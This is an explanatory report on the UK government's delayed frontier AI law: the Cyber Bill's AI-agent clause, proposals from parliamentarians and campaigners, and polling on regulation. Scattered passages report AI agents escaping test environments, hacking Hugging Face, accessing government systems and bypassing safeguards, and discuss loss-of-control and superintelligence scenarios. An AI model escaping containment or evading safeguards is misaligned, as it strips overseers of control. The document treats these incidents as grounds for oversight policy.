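The agreement may not have to come first. The G20 works by consensus and cannot pass laws, so its members would have to implement even a strong compact themselves. Britain could prepare its own law during the negotiations and adjust it to fit the result. The American government may also be hard to persuade, since it and Britain both refused to sign the much vaguer Paris declaration in 2025.

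Putting the agreement first also leaves very little time to keep the manifesto promise. If ministers waited for the Manchester summit, opened a consultation in December 2027 and took as long to respond as the government did after the 2023 white paper, they would publish their response in October 2028. A bill introduced the following month would have nine months before the latest possible election date, in August 2029. The Cyber Bill had already been in Parliament for nearly thirteen months by 6 December 2026. To keep the promise, Burnham would have to consult before the summit or move much faster than the government usually does.

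Burnham may begin putting safeguards in place before the summit. Business Quarter reported his view that governments might need to do so because the technology was developing so quickly. Barker also thought Burnham's timeline could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". A Cabinet committee can take decisions that bind every department, so it could settle the disagreement Breese described and give one minister the job of preparing a bill. It could equally spend its time on cyber defence and economic growth.

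The government's Budget also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The extra money should let AISI test more models more thoroughly, as long as developers keep sending them.

### Comparison with the manifesto

The table compares each part of the manifesto promise with the closest thing Burnham's government had done by 6 December 2026.

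| Words in the manifesto | Closest measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "introducing" | The clause on AI agents, tabled on 19 October | Introduces a power to make rules later |
| "binding regulation" | Future regulations under the clause, with penalties | None written yet; AISI's testing is voluntary, and the Compact is only a proposal |
| "the handful of companies" | Regulated persons under the Cyber Bill | Mostly service providers and their suppliers; developers covered only in some cases |
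| "developing" | Powers to investigate after a system is compromised | No duties on training, or on testing before release |
| "the most powerful AI models" | AI agents | No requirement that the agent be powerful |
| "safe development and use" | Cyber defences, incident planning and AISI's evaluations | Much more about use than development |

The clause is the closest the government has come to binding rules. By the test set out at the start, a clause in a bill on another subject can count towards the promise if it places duties on the developers. This one does not do so directly, but if later regulations required a frontier developer to open its systems to inspectors or test a model after an incident, Labour could fairly claim to have delivered a small part of its promise.

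The gap is widest at the development stage. Narayan and Burnham both warned about what AI systems might do before they are released, or if they are never released, especially if they began to build their successors. The only new legal powers in prospect would apply once something had gone wrong in a system that the Cyber Bill protects.

Some of what the government did was not part of the manifesto promise, but may protect people sooner than a law on developers would have. Closing the 1,352 vulnerabilities, for example, stops attackers from exploiting them even with a model from a country that ignores British law.

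### Reynolds's argument against a law

On 6 December, six days after Burnham's evidence, Reynolds opposed both a law and compulsory testing before release, for fear of losing access to frontier models. He also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, Constantin reported. His opposition went further than Burnham's position that international principles should come first, which would still allow a British law afterwards. Narayan had promised in October to legislate wherever necessary, although he had told a party conference audience in September that copyright law already prevented companies from training frontier models in Britain.

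Losing access would be serious for a government that relies on frontier AI to defend its networks. In October Smith had given the example of somebody using OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that by one estimate runs on 70% of websites. A country without the newest models might learn of such flaws later than its attackers. But Reynolds named no developer that had threatened to withdraw, and his argument would apply to almost any British rule that American companies disliked.

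Reynolds's timing was awkward because the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, and Burnham wanted independent experts to be able to check developers' work. Reynolds could agree with both of them and still want the testing to be voluntary, but Britain would then be asking the G20 to accept a principle it was unwilling to enforce at home.

The Lords were due to return to the Cyber Bill the next day. If Smith read it correctly, the bill's AI clause could eventually let ministers make a developer test a model, but only after an agent might have escaped control and compromised a protected system. Reynolds had ruled out requiring the same test before release, when it might have prevented such an incident.

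## Who has pressed for the law, and what have they asked for?

People who called for an AI bill between 2024 and 2026 wanted different things. Some wanted what Labour had promised, which was binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Others wanted a regulator for every use of AI, a ban on systems far more capable than people, or a power to switch off dangerous systems. Ministers often answered one of these demands while ignoring the rest.

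### Keeping the manifesto promise

The most persistent campaigners were the MPs and peers who kept asking when the bill was coming. Ministers gave most of the dates they later missed in answer to these questions, which achieved little else. When an MP asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", the minister replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Hansard. A written question in April 2026 was about independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with "dangerous offensive capabilities". Narayan answered that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, although the question was only about systems with those capabilities.

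Few of the questioners described the law they wanted. Sarah Olney did in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), where she asked Liz Kendall to put AISI on a statutory footing and give it regulatory powers over the most advanced systems. Peter Kyle's narrow bill would have made the institute permanent, but he never proposed turning it into a regulator.

Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor and crossbench peer, proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that would test models before and after release. He told peers in June 2026 that AISI had been the only non-American government body with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. He warned, according to Parallel Parliament, that a future government that shared Donald Trump's view of AI could close AISI overnight. He wanted AISI to advise on whether AI designed by other AI was safe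 to use, and ministers to act on that advice, if necessary by using "Henry VIII powers" to amend acts of Parliament through secondary legislation. His bill did not progress because it was not drawn in the ballot that allocates debating time.

Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan in September 2026 after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

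Onwurah has also proposed barring companies from selling a model in Britain if they skip AISI's testing. A developer that refused to cooperate would lose its British sales, so nobody would have to work out how large a fine would change its mind. The ban would also reverse the assurance Kyle gave companies in Munich. It would not apply to a developer that takes the test and does badly, so Parliament would still have to decide what happens in that case. It would also miss models that developers give away.

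Outside Parliament, the main organiser was ControlAI, a non-profit that warns superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, complained to City AM in September 2025 that there was "still no bill in sight" more than a year after Labour took office, and that every delay put people at risk. ControlAI asked MPs and peers to support a statement recognising superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. More than 100 had backed it by June 2026, and more than 125 by July, according to Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

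That is still fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. The statement was also fairly easy for a Labour MP to support, because its second half was party policy. When Lord Watson of Invergowrie asked Baroness Lloyd in June why the government had dropped its commitment, he mentioned that he had joined.

### A regulator for every use of AI

Lord Holmes wanted a much broader law. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, before Labour had written its manifesto. The bill would have created an AI Authority to find gaps between existing regulators and make sure they took a consistent approach. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have had to appoint a responsible officer and allow accredited outsiders to audit it. Developers would have had to give the authority a record of the third-party data they trained on.

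The bill passed the Lords in May 2024 but had not become law when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but it had not become law when the session ended in April 2026. A private member's bill cannot be carried over into the next session, so he would have to introduce it again.

He was still arguing for the same kind of law that June. His examples were benefit claimants, teachers, teenagers and people whose job applications AI had rejected without their knowledge. He said it was false that a country must choose between regulation and innovation, a claim he thought recurred with "tedious inevitability", and pointed to telecoms, where he thought regulation had helped the industry grow.

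Holmes's bill would not have delivered the manifesto promise. It would have covered a recruitment agency as well as OpenAI, but it would not have required developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. It did at least give ministers a text to adopt or reject, while the government never produced one for its own policy.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, also wanted a general law. It published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, after spending more than a year on the subject and receiving over 70 written submissions. The committee called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses, prior approval for high-risk activities and strong sanctions. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on AI that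 tries to infer people's emotions.

Most of the harms that concerned the committee come from the use of AI: profiling prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, flagging workers for discipline without good reason, and scanning faces in public. A law for a handful of frontier developers would do little about these. But the committee also thought that large companies had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. It wanted due diligence duties on developers as well, and Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, described the plan as regulating the entire AI supply chain. The committee's call for duties on developers was similar to the manifesto's, though made for different reasons.

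Other peers wanted more thought before anyone wrote a bill. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, wanted a committee of both Houses to examine a draft. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human fertilisation and embryology in the 1980s, followed by a Green Paper and a White Paper. Campaigners against superintelligence also liked this comparison. In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026, a speaker recalled that Warnock had helped to set a global standard before the science made it necessary (Hansard, 2026). Her committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos. It is an encouraging precedent for making rules early, but the process was slow, and Parliament did not legislate until 1990, six years after Warnock reported.

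### A ban on superintelligence

By early 2026 some parliamentarians had moved on from the manifesto promise to the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, called its arrival "the most pressing issue facing humanity" in a debate he opened on 8 January (Hansard, 2026). A few weeks later, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. Lord Leong, for the government, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard, 2026).

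Sobel turned this concern into a bill, which he introduced on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted the bill and published it the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in Britain, with fines or imprisonment for offenders, and would monitor and restrict work leading up to them. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

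Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition as covering AI that can seriously damage national security because of its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This describes what campaigners fear more precisely than a computing threshold would, but it would be difficult to apply. A developer could not easily tell in advance whether a system it was training would meet the definition, and by the time anyone had proved that it did, the authorities might no longer be able to prosecute. That is presumably why the bill also restricts earlier work, although there would then be disputes over which research is a step towards superintelligence and which is ordinary progress in AI.

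If Narayan was right that Britain lacked the means to build superintelligence, a domestic ban would do the country almost no harm, but it would not prevent much either. The duty to negotiate matters more. Sobel accepted that his bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but hoped it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They wanted a "coalition of the willing", which suggests they did not expect every country to join at once.

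The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and without government support it had very little chance of becoming law. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech in prime time but no right to a full debate later. The bill's second reading was listed for 13 November, a Friday. Bills of this kind usually come last on a Friday, and if MPs run out of time before reaching one, a single objection is enough to stop it.

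ControlAI was therefore behind two different requests. More than 125 parliamentarians supported its statement on binding regulation. Two months later, the letter backing a ban had just over 70 signatures. Some of the difference may be due to who was asked and when, but a politician could easily want OpenAI to submit its models for testing without wanting to imprison people for building a more capable one.

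Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published its call for a general AI bill six days after he introduced his ban. Both proposals came from groups led by a Labour MP, but neither was the law in the party's manifesto.

### A power to switch systems off

A smaller group wanted emergency powers. While the Cyber Bill was in the Commons, Sobel proposed what he called a "kill-switch" amendment to protect critical national infrastructure from autonomous AI. The amendment did not make it into the bill, and in July he encouraged the Lords to take it up.

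Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment that would have let the government shut down data centres and dangerous AI systems in response to a threat to national security. He called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). He had already supported AI Red Lines, an international campaign for limits that no AI should cross, and had told peers in January about a large espionage operation in which attackers used AI agents (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026).

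A shutdown power is easier to defend than most of the other proposals. It places no burden on developers unless something goes badly wrong, and ministers would not need to define a frontier model or write a safety standard before asking for it. Its weakness is its limited reach abroad. Ministers could order a data centre in Slough to turn off its machines, but if the system was running in Virginia they could only cut off its British customers. They could do even less about an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Kelly also raised the problem that British firms depend on foreign technology, so switching it off would be painful for them.

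Sobel thought the power had limits and would not solve the "deeper problem" of superintelligence. The power would not have replaced the promised bill either, because a government that has never tested a model would struggle to judge when to shut it down.

### The committee report of November 2026

The most detailed proposal for a frontier law came from Liam Byrne's committee of MPs, which had already been looking at AI through an inquiry on the workforce. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), which dates from before the committee changed its name, includes evidence from the computer scientists Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall in April. The committee made safety a separate inquiry in the autumn.

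Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulating AI. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but had written an article for The Times. He said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The committee held its hearing on 13 October, more than two years after the first King's Speech. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. MPs put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials. According to Byrne, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the companies were in "disarray" over what rules were needed, and officials admitted the government had not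 decided how or when it would act.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* followed on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so it is hard for ministers to dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The committee based its case on trust. AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, and the MPs argued that people and businesses would not adopt technology they did not trust. They cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to economic output, but that figure covers AI as a whole and does not show how much of the gain depends on regulating frontier developers. They also hoped Britain could export its skill in testing AI, which Lawrence and Hall had discussed in April.

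The MPs then listed ten gaps in British law. The table compares these with the narrow bill that Kyle planned in 2024, as far as ministers and the press described it.

| Gap | What is missing | Would the narrow bill have filled it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable harm | Agreed definitions and limits on risk | No; each company would have set its own limits |
| Access to models | A legal right for the state to examine them | Probably, if testing was compulsory |
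| Verification | Independent checks on developers' safety claims | Partly, through AISI's tests |
| Training and internal use | Enforceable controls and containment before release | Only as far as companies' own safety frameworks covered this |
| Evidence before release | Proof of safety before the public gets the model | Partly; companies had promised to assess their models |
| Incidents | A duty to report them | Not mentioned |
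| Power to stop | Authority to restrict or halt deployment | Not mentioned |
| Irreversible release | Extra safeguards where a developer cannot recall a model | Not mentioned |
| Liability | Adequate ways to get redress | Not mentioned |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who raise concerns | Not mentioned |

The narrow bill would have filled at most one gap fully and three others in part. Kyle had wanted a modest law that companies could accept, but by late 2026 a committee with a Labour majority considered such a law far from enough. The delay has made the promise harder to keep, because a bill that would have counted as keeping it in 2025 would now disappoint many of the people asking for one.

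To fill the gaps, the committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to halt the training or deployment of a model. Keeping the two bodies apart makes sense because AISI depends on voluntary cooperation and its ability to hire specialists, and the MPs wanted to protect both. Engineers at an AI company may talk less freely to a tester who can also shut down their project. But the regulator would need enough expertise of its own to understand AISI's findings, and few people have it.

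The power to halt training goes further than anything Kyle proposed. It would deal with the danger that most worried the former employees and other campaigners of their generation, a model that causes harm inside the company before anyone outside has seen it. But a British regulator cannot stop a training run in Texas. It could threaten to keep the finished model out of the British market, and it would have more direct authority over work done in Britain, including at London-based Google DeepMind. The committee recognised the difficulty and issued a call for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency.

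The MPs thought that one law would not be enough, and suggested combining rules on known risks with four other measures: a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and the international convention. A general duty is useful because Parliament cannot list dangers that nobody has discovered yet. But it would be vague until somebody decided how much harm was acceptable, and the committee thought the government and Parliament should decide that.

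### OpenAI asks for rules

In September 2026 OpenAI called for UK rules on the few largest AI developers, which is very close to what Labour's manifesto promised. OpenAI is one of the companies that promise was meant to bind.

The company may have meant it, since a company that would like to be more careful but fears losing ground to its rivals has an honest reason to want rules that bind them all. Burnham told MPs in November that he had "picked up" from people in the leading laboratories that intervention was needed, and that even they were becoming worried about the speed of development and the lack of guardrails (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

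OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to speak up. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and asking for regulation is a good way to look responsible after an accident. Supporting a narrow law could also help prevent a stricter one, and Sobel's bill, which included prison sentences, appeared the same month. OpenAI was already cooperating with AISI, so a legal duty to cooperate might require little change from it while binding any competitor that wasn't cooperating.

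The proposed rules would apply only to the largest developers and leave start-ups alone, so the proposal doesn't fit well with the common suspicion that large companies ask for regulation to burden smaller ones. The suspicion might fit better if the rules eventually covered open models, which compete with OpenAI's paid products and which a developer cannot recall after release.

None of these motives can be ruled out, and they could all be true at once. Whatever the motive, the call weakens the fear that regulation would drive American companies away. A company that has asked for rules is unlikely to leave because it gets them, unless they are much stricter than it wanted. But the call doesn't show how Meta or Google would react, and Byrne's description of the October hearing suggests that the companies disagreed.

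Companies could also influence policy less publicly. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what the government had done to assess it.

### Who opposed legislation

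Relatively few politicians other than ministers argued openly against a law, but those who did made some reasonable points. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, told the June debate that AI was one of the few growing sectors of the British economy and that the last thing it needed was more regulation. He thought red tape would favour established companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". He also argued that Anthropic's decision to let AISI evaluate Mythos showed that companies had a commercial incentive to take safety seriously.

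Young was mainly arguing against a cross-sector regulator. His point about upstarts is a strong objection to Holmes's bill, which would have put duties on any business using AI, but a weak one to rules for a handful of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

His point about Mythos is harder to answer. Watson used the same model to argue the other way in the same debate. Anthropic had judged it too dangerous to release to the public, but Watson warned that a "more blindly profit-driven company" might choose differently. The two agreed that Anthropic had behaved well but disagreed about whether the next company would, and one example of good behaviour cannot settle that.

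Lord Harper, another Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator but would have supported a short act requiring existing regulators to apply a set of principles. He wanted it passed quickly, so that Parliament would not still be discussing it in seven years. He praised AISI as the thing Britain was doing well. His plan would leave frontier developers under voluntary arrangements.

Lord Black of Brentwood, a supporter of a law and deputy chairman of the Telegraph's parent company, argued that big technology companies "will not flee" from proportionate rules. As proof, he said that Google had just promised publishers more control over the use of their work after Britain's competition regulator imposed conditions on its search business. However, Google had a large and profitable British search business to protect, and an AI lab with few British customers might decide differently.

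MPs who wanted regulation often argued more from fairness than from the risk of catastrophe. In a Commons debate in December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed pointed out that somebody can audit the work when a person provides a regulated service, but that there was no equivalent when an AI tool provided it (Hansard (2025)). Opponents rarely addressed this argument.

### What the campaigns changed

None of the campaigns got the government to introduce the promised bill or even consult on it. Jonathan Reynolds said he opposed a frontier AI law eighteen days after Byrne's committee, which scrutinises Reynolds's department, had recommended one.

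The Cyber Bill's clause on AI agents is the clearest evidence that pressure from Parliament influenced ministers. Sobel and Clement-Jones had proposed amendments to the bill for emergency powers over runaway AI, and ministers added a clause about loss of control weeks later. They did not adopt the proposed remedy, since the powers described so far are for investigating an incident and testing models, not for switching anything off. The Hugging Face attack could also explain the change. It frightened people who had never heard of either amendment, and ministers might have acted after it without prompting from Parliament.

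Burnham's four principles of 30 November are weaker evidence of the committee's influence. Byrne told him that they echoed "a lot of the principles" in the committee's report, and two of them address gaps the MPs had identified, in incident reporting and independent verification. Burnham also suggested that independent experts might be embedded in the laboratories. But independent oversight was already a Labour idea, and he left out the legal power to stop a model. Including that power would have been much better evidence that the report had changed his mind.

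Burnham credited AISI, foreign leaders and the laboratories. He also faced news that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On this account, the people who persuaded him were mostly officials and executives who already had his attention, although campaigners may have helped make the subject respectable before he took it up.

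The signatories of the September letter had asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and he adopted a milder version of that idea. He said the same month that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda. The signatories wanted a treaty against superintelligence, but the Manchester Compact would let companies continue to develop it as long as people stayed in control.

Campaigners were better at drawing attention to the delay than at getting ministers to explain it. Without Holmes's question in April 2025, for example, there would have been no public deadline for the consultation. Ministers could avoid explaining the delay partly because "an AI bill" could mean so many things. Byrne's committee made this harder by proposing a specific frontier law. Under the usual two-month convention, the government is due to reply to the committee by 18 January 2027.

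## What does the British public think about binding AI rules?

Large majorities of British adults tell pollsters they want stronger laws on AI, and about four in five favour compulsory safety testing. A smaller majority supports a ban on superintelligence. People have little trust in AI companies or the government to manage the technology. But hardly any poll questions describe the law Labour promised, and none of the answers shows that it would decide many votes.

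Most of the organisations behind the surveys have their own position on AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), written with the Alan Turing Institute, argues for listening to the public when making AI policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute then ran a shorter poll about regulation alone, which its associate director described in an opinion piece, *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). ControlAI, which published *2025 Poll Results*, campaigns against superintelligence. The Tony Blair Institute, the think tank that published *What the UK Thinks about AI*, wants Britain to adopt AI faster. Diffusion's *UK Compass* includes advice for campaigners on how to argue for regulation. The pollster YouGov also runs its own polls on AI.

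| Survey | Pollster | Funder or client | Fieldwork | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute | NatCen | UK Research and Innovation, a public body | 25 October to 24 November 2024 | 3,513 |
| ControlAI | YouGov | ControlAI | 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 |
| Tony Blair Institute | Ipsos | Tony Blair Institute | 30 May to 4 June 2025 | 3,727 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute follow-up (Parker) | Not named | Ada Lovelace Institute | September 2025 | 1,928 |
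| YouGov on threats to humanity | YouGov | YouGov | 4 December 2025 | 1,287 |
| Diffusion | YouGov | Diffusion, with the Minderoo Foundation | December 2025 | 2,911 |

NatCen and Ipsos recruit their panels by random selection, while YouGov weights the answers of volunteers to match the population. All these samples are large enough that chance affects the results much less than the wording of the questions does.

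### Laws in general

In autumn 2024, NatCen asked people what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI, and let them choose several answers. The most common answer was laws and regulation (72%), ahead of a way to appeal against decisions made by AI (65%).

This is often quoted as support for legislation, but the question was about comfort. Someone might feel reassured by a law without thinking Parliament urgently needs to pass one. NatCen also asked the same people about eight uses of AI, including cancer scans, benefit claims and driverless cars. Many were probably thinking about AI used in a hospital or jobcentre, which a law on frontier developers would barely affect.

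When Diffusion asked more directly, 85% of respondents said that Britain needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, and 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. This is better evidence against the government's position, because the voluntary option was close to the arrangement Britain had for frontier developers. It still doesn't establish which laws people wanted. Just over half of the sample were "extremely" concerned about deepfakes, which are largely a separate problem from frontier safety.

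People may also want AI laws because they fear for their jobs. The pollster Opinium ran a survey for King's College London's *AI and the future of work* between 16 and 22 April 2026. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reported that the survey found strong support for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining. Workers who fear redundancy may well want AI regulated, but testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would not protect their jobs.

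### Compulsory testing

ControlAI found that 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI. Of all the questions in these polls, this was the closest to the narrow bill Peter Kyle planned, as the press described it. Eight months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute also found 82% in favour of mandatory safety testing, according to Parker. The questions differed and both organisations want more regulation, so the matching figures are partly coincidence. Even so, the polls would have to overstate support by more than 30 points for the true figure to be a minority.

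Neither result, as published, refers specifically to testing before release. In response to another of the institute's questions, 89% agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe". That is a much stricter rule than compulsory testing, because developers would have to prove a product safe before releasing it. A minister could not fairly cite the 89% as support for Kyle's bill, which had no known power to stop a release.

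Many people also want the government or regulators to be able to intervene. In 2024, 88% told NatCen it was important that the government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Diffusion found that 78% favoured giving the government power to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, including 44% who strongly preferred this to the alternative.

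### A ban on superintelligence

Support is lower for banning certain kinds of AI than for testing AI. In ControlAI's January 2025 poll, 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 22 points fewer than supported testing. A ban on AI that can improve itself got 63%, and a ban on AI that can break out of its environment got 75%. People seem more willing to forbid a specific dangerous behaviour than a high level of intelligence.

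The more modest measures were more popular than the ban, but readers could easily have missed this because the first report of the poll, *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025), put the ban in its headline. The poll also came 20 months before Alex Sobel introduced his bill, so respondents were not judging that bill's prison sentences or its restrictions on earlier research.

People who fear AI don't necessarily support a ban. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, but only 29% were very concerned. Someone who is somewhat concerned about a possible future threat could reasonably prefer testing to a ban.

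### Trust in companies and government

Diffusion found that 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48% who did not trust it at all. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 poll, 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, Parker reported.

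People who want AI laws but don't trust the government probably want a body independent of both ministers and industry. Diffusion scored institutions by subtracting unfavourable answers from favourable ones. Independent regulators scored +26, the highest of any institution, while AI companies scored −24 and American AI companies −33. AISI scored −8, mostly because people hadn't heard of it; 54% had no opinion. So although ministers present the institute as Britain's main protection against dangerous models, it isn't reassuring many people, whatever the quality of its work.

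When NatCen asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, and let people choose more than one answer, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the developers. Those over 55 preferred the regulator, while those aged 18 to 44 preferred the developers.

Some of the distrust may have been of Keir Starmer himself, who was near the bottom of Diffusion's favourability list along with Elon Musk. Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer, so a new poll might give the government a better score without any change in AI policy.

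### What happens when safety has a price

People readily agree with a safety rule when nobody mentions its drawbacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute tried to correct for this by adding "even if this slows things down" to the statement that 89% agreed with, but a delay of unknown length to unnamed products is a minor drawback. Parker reports that 38% in the same poll agreed that Britain should try "to keep up with other countries on AI, even if this means lighter rules". That is more than three times the share who chose voluntary guidelines in Diffusion's survey.

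The closest result came from an undated survey that the research company Public First published after the Bletchley summit. Asked to choose, 39% preferred keeping Britain at the technological frontier, while 43% preferred developing AI responsibly, even if other countries such as China took the lead. The disagreement did not follow party lines.

The forced choice alone does not explain Public First's close result, because Diffusion also made people choose, between safety and economic opportunity, and still found 78% support for the power to halt risky systems. People may worry more about falling behind China than about losing some growth. Public First's survey may also predate some of the public's concern.

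Diffusion tested the effect of wording by dividing its sample at random and asking how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. In the group that heard only that question, 53% called it extremely or very important. When the question added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", the figure was 63%. When it asked about doing so before China, the figure was 55%, with more people at both extremes. Since a change in wording can move an answer by ten points, a 60% result for a ban deserves more caution than an 85% result for stronger laws.

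Campaigns also choose which questions to ask. ControlAI described one of its comparisons as between "the current unregulated approach" and a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If respondents saw similar words, few would have had much reason to pick the unregulated approach. Organisations on the other side can do the same. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), from a Washington think tank, appeared two days before Labour's first King's Speech. Ministers and campaigners could both accurately cite its findings in their favour. It reported that 56% wanted policymakers to move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences, but that 70% of the same sample wanted AI companies to be legally accountable when things went wrong.

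Poll findings also change as people repeat them. Ritchie wrote that 89% of the public wanted a new independent AI regulator. The result Parker published was that 89% thought it important for AI to be regulated independently. Existing regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office could arguably do that.

None of these questions matches the choice that Jonathan Reynolds described in December 2026, between a British safety law and access to the newest models. The closest was a statement in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll that the government should favour British AI companies even if the country had to go without more powerful foreign products. Fewer than a quarter disagreed. But the statement was about helping domestic industry, and people may be more willing to give up a foreign chatbot in principle than to lose the one they use at work.

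### Labour voters and the next election

Support for stronger laws does not depend much on party. Ritchie reports that Diffusion found such support among supporters of every party and in every region. Even among the 16% of the sample most hopeful about AI, 79% wanted stronger laws. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, examined how political outlook affects attitudes to AI, and NatCen described the desire for laws as widely held across political orientations.

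Voters are more divided along party lines over other policies on AI companies. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK?* found that 55–58% of people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green favoured a tax on AI, compared with 38% of Conservative and 34% of Reform UK voters. A safety law would probably divide Labour's supporters from its opponents less than a tax would.

The sharper difference is between the voters Labour has kept and those it has lost. In December 2025, only about 44% of Labour's 2024 voters would have voted for the party again. Diffusion found that those who were leaving, whom Labour needs to win back, worried more about AI and saw more risks in it than those who were staying.

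That doesn't mean AI drove them away, or that a bill would bring them back, because voters who have lost faith in a government may be more worried about many things. Diffusion suggests that distrust of the state sends people who are anxious about AI towards Reform, but its own regional figures fit this poorly. Complete distrust of the government on AI was lower in Scotland (51%) than in the East Midlands (64%), yet Reform had gained more in Scotland (21 points, against 11).

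Diffusion also argues that supporters of regulation are more politically active. It compares groups such as "Alarmed Populists", 57% of whom had signed a petition in the past year, with "Market Optimists", 45% of whom had done nothing political. But 79% of the Market Optimists, the hopeful group, want stronger laws, so this largely compares two sets of supporters.

None of the results above comes from a question that made people rank rules for frontier developers against the NHS or the cost of living. A voter can support compulsory testing in a poll and never think about it again. Ritchie, who wants Labour to legislate, accepted in 2026 that AI safety was not yet leading conversations on the doorstep, though he expected AI to be a defining issue there by 2029. The issue's low priority may help explain why ministers could ignore an 82% majority with so little political damage.

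### Did opinion move during the delay?

The best measure of change is a question asked in both surveys about what would make people more comfortable with AI. The share choosing laws and regulation rose from 62% in the first survey, in November 2022 (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2023), to 72% in the second. With samples of about 4,000 and 3,500, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than two or three points. But the first survey left out Northern Ireland and the second recruited extra people from some groups, so the Ada Lovelace Institute treats the change as indicative, not conclusive.

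The ten-point rise between the two surveys cannot show how people reacted to Labour's delay. The delay had barely begun when NatCen finished the second survey on 24 November 2024, three months before the press first reported that the bill had slipped. The Conservatives were in government for most of the time between the surveys.

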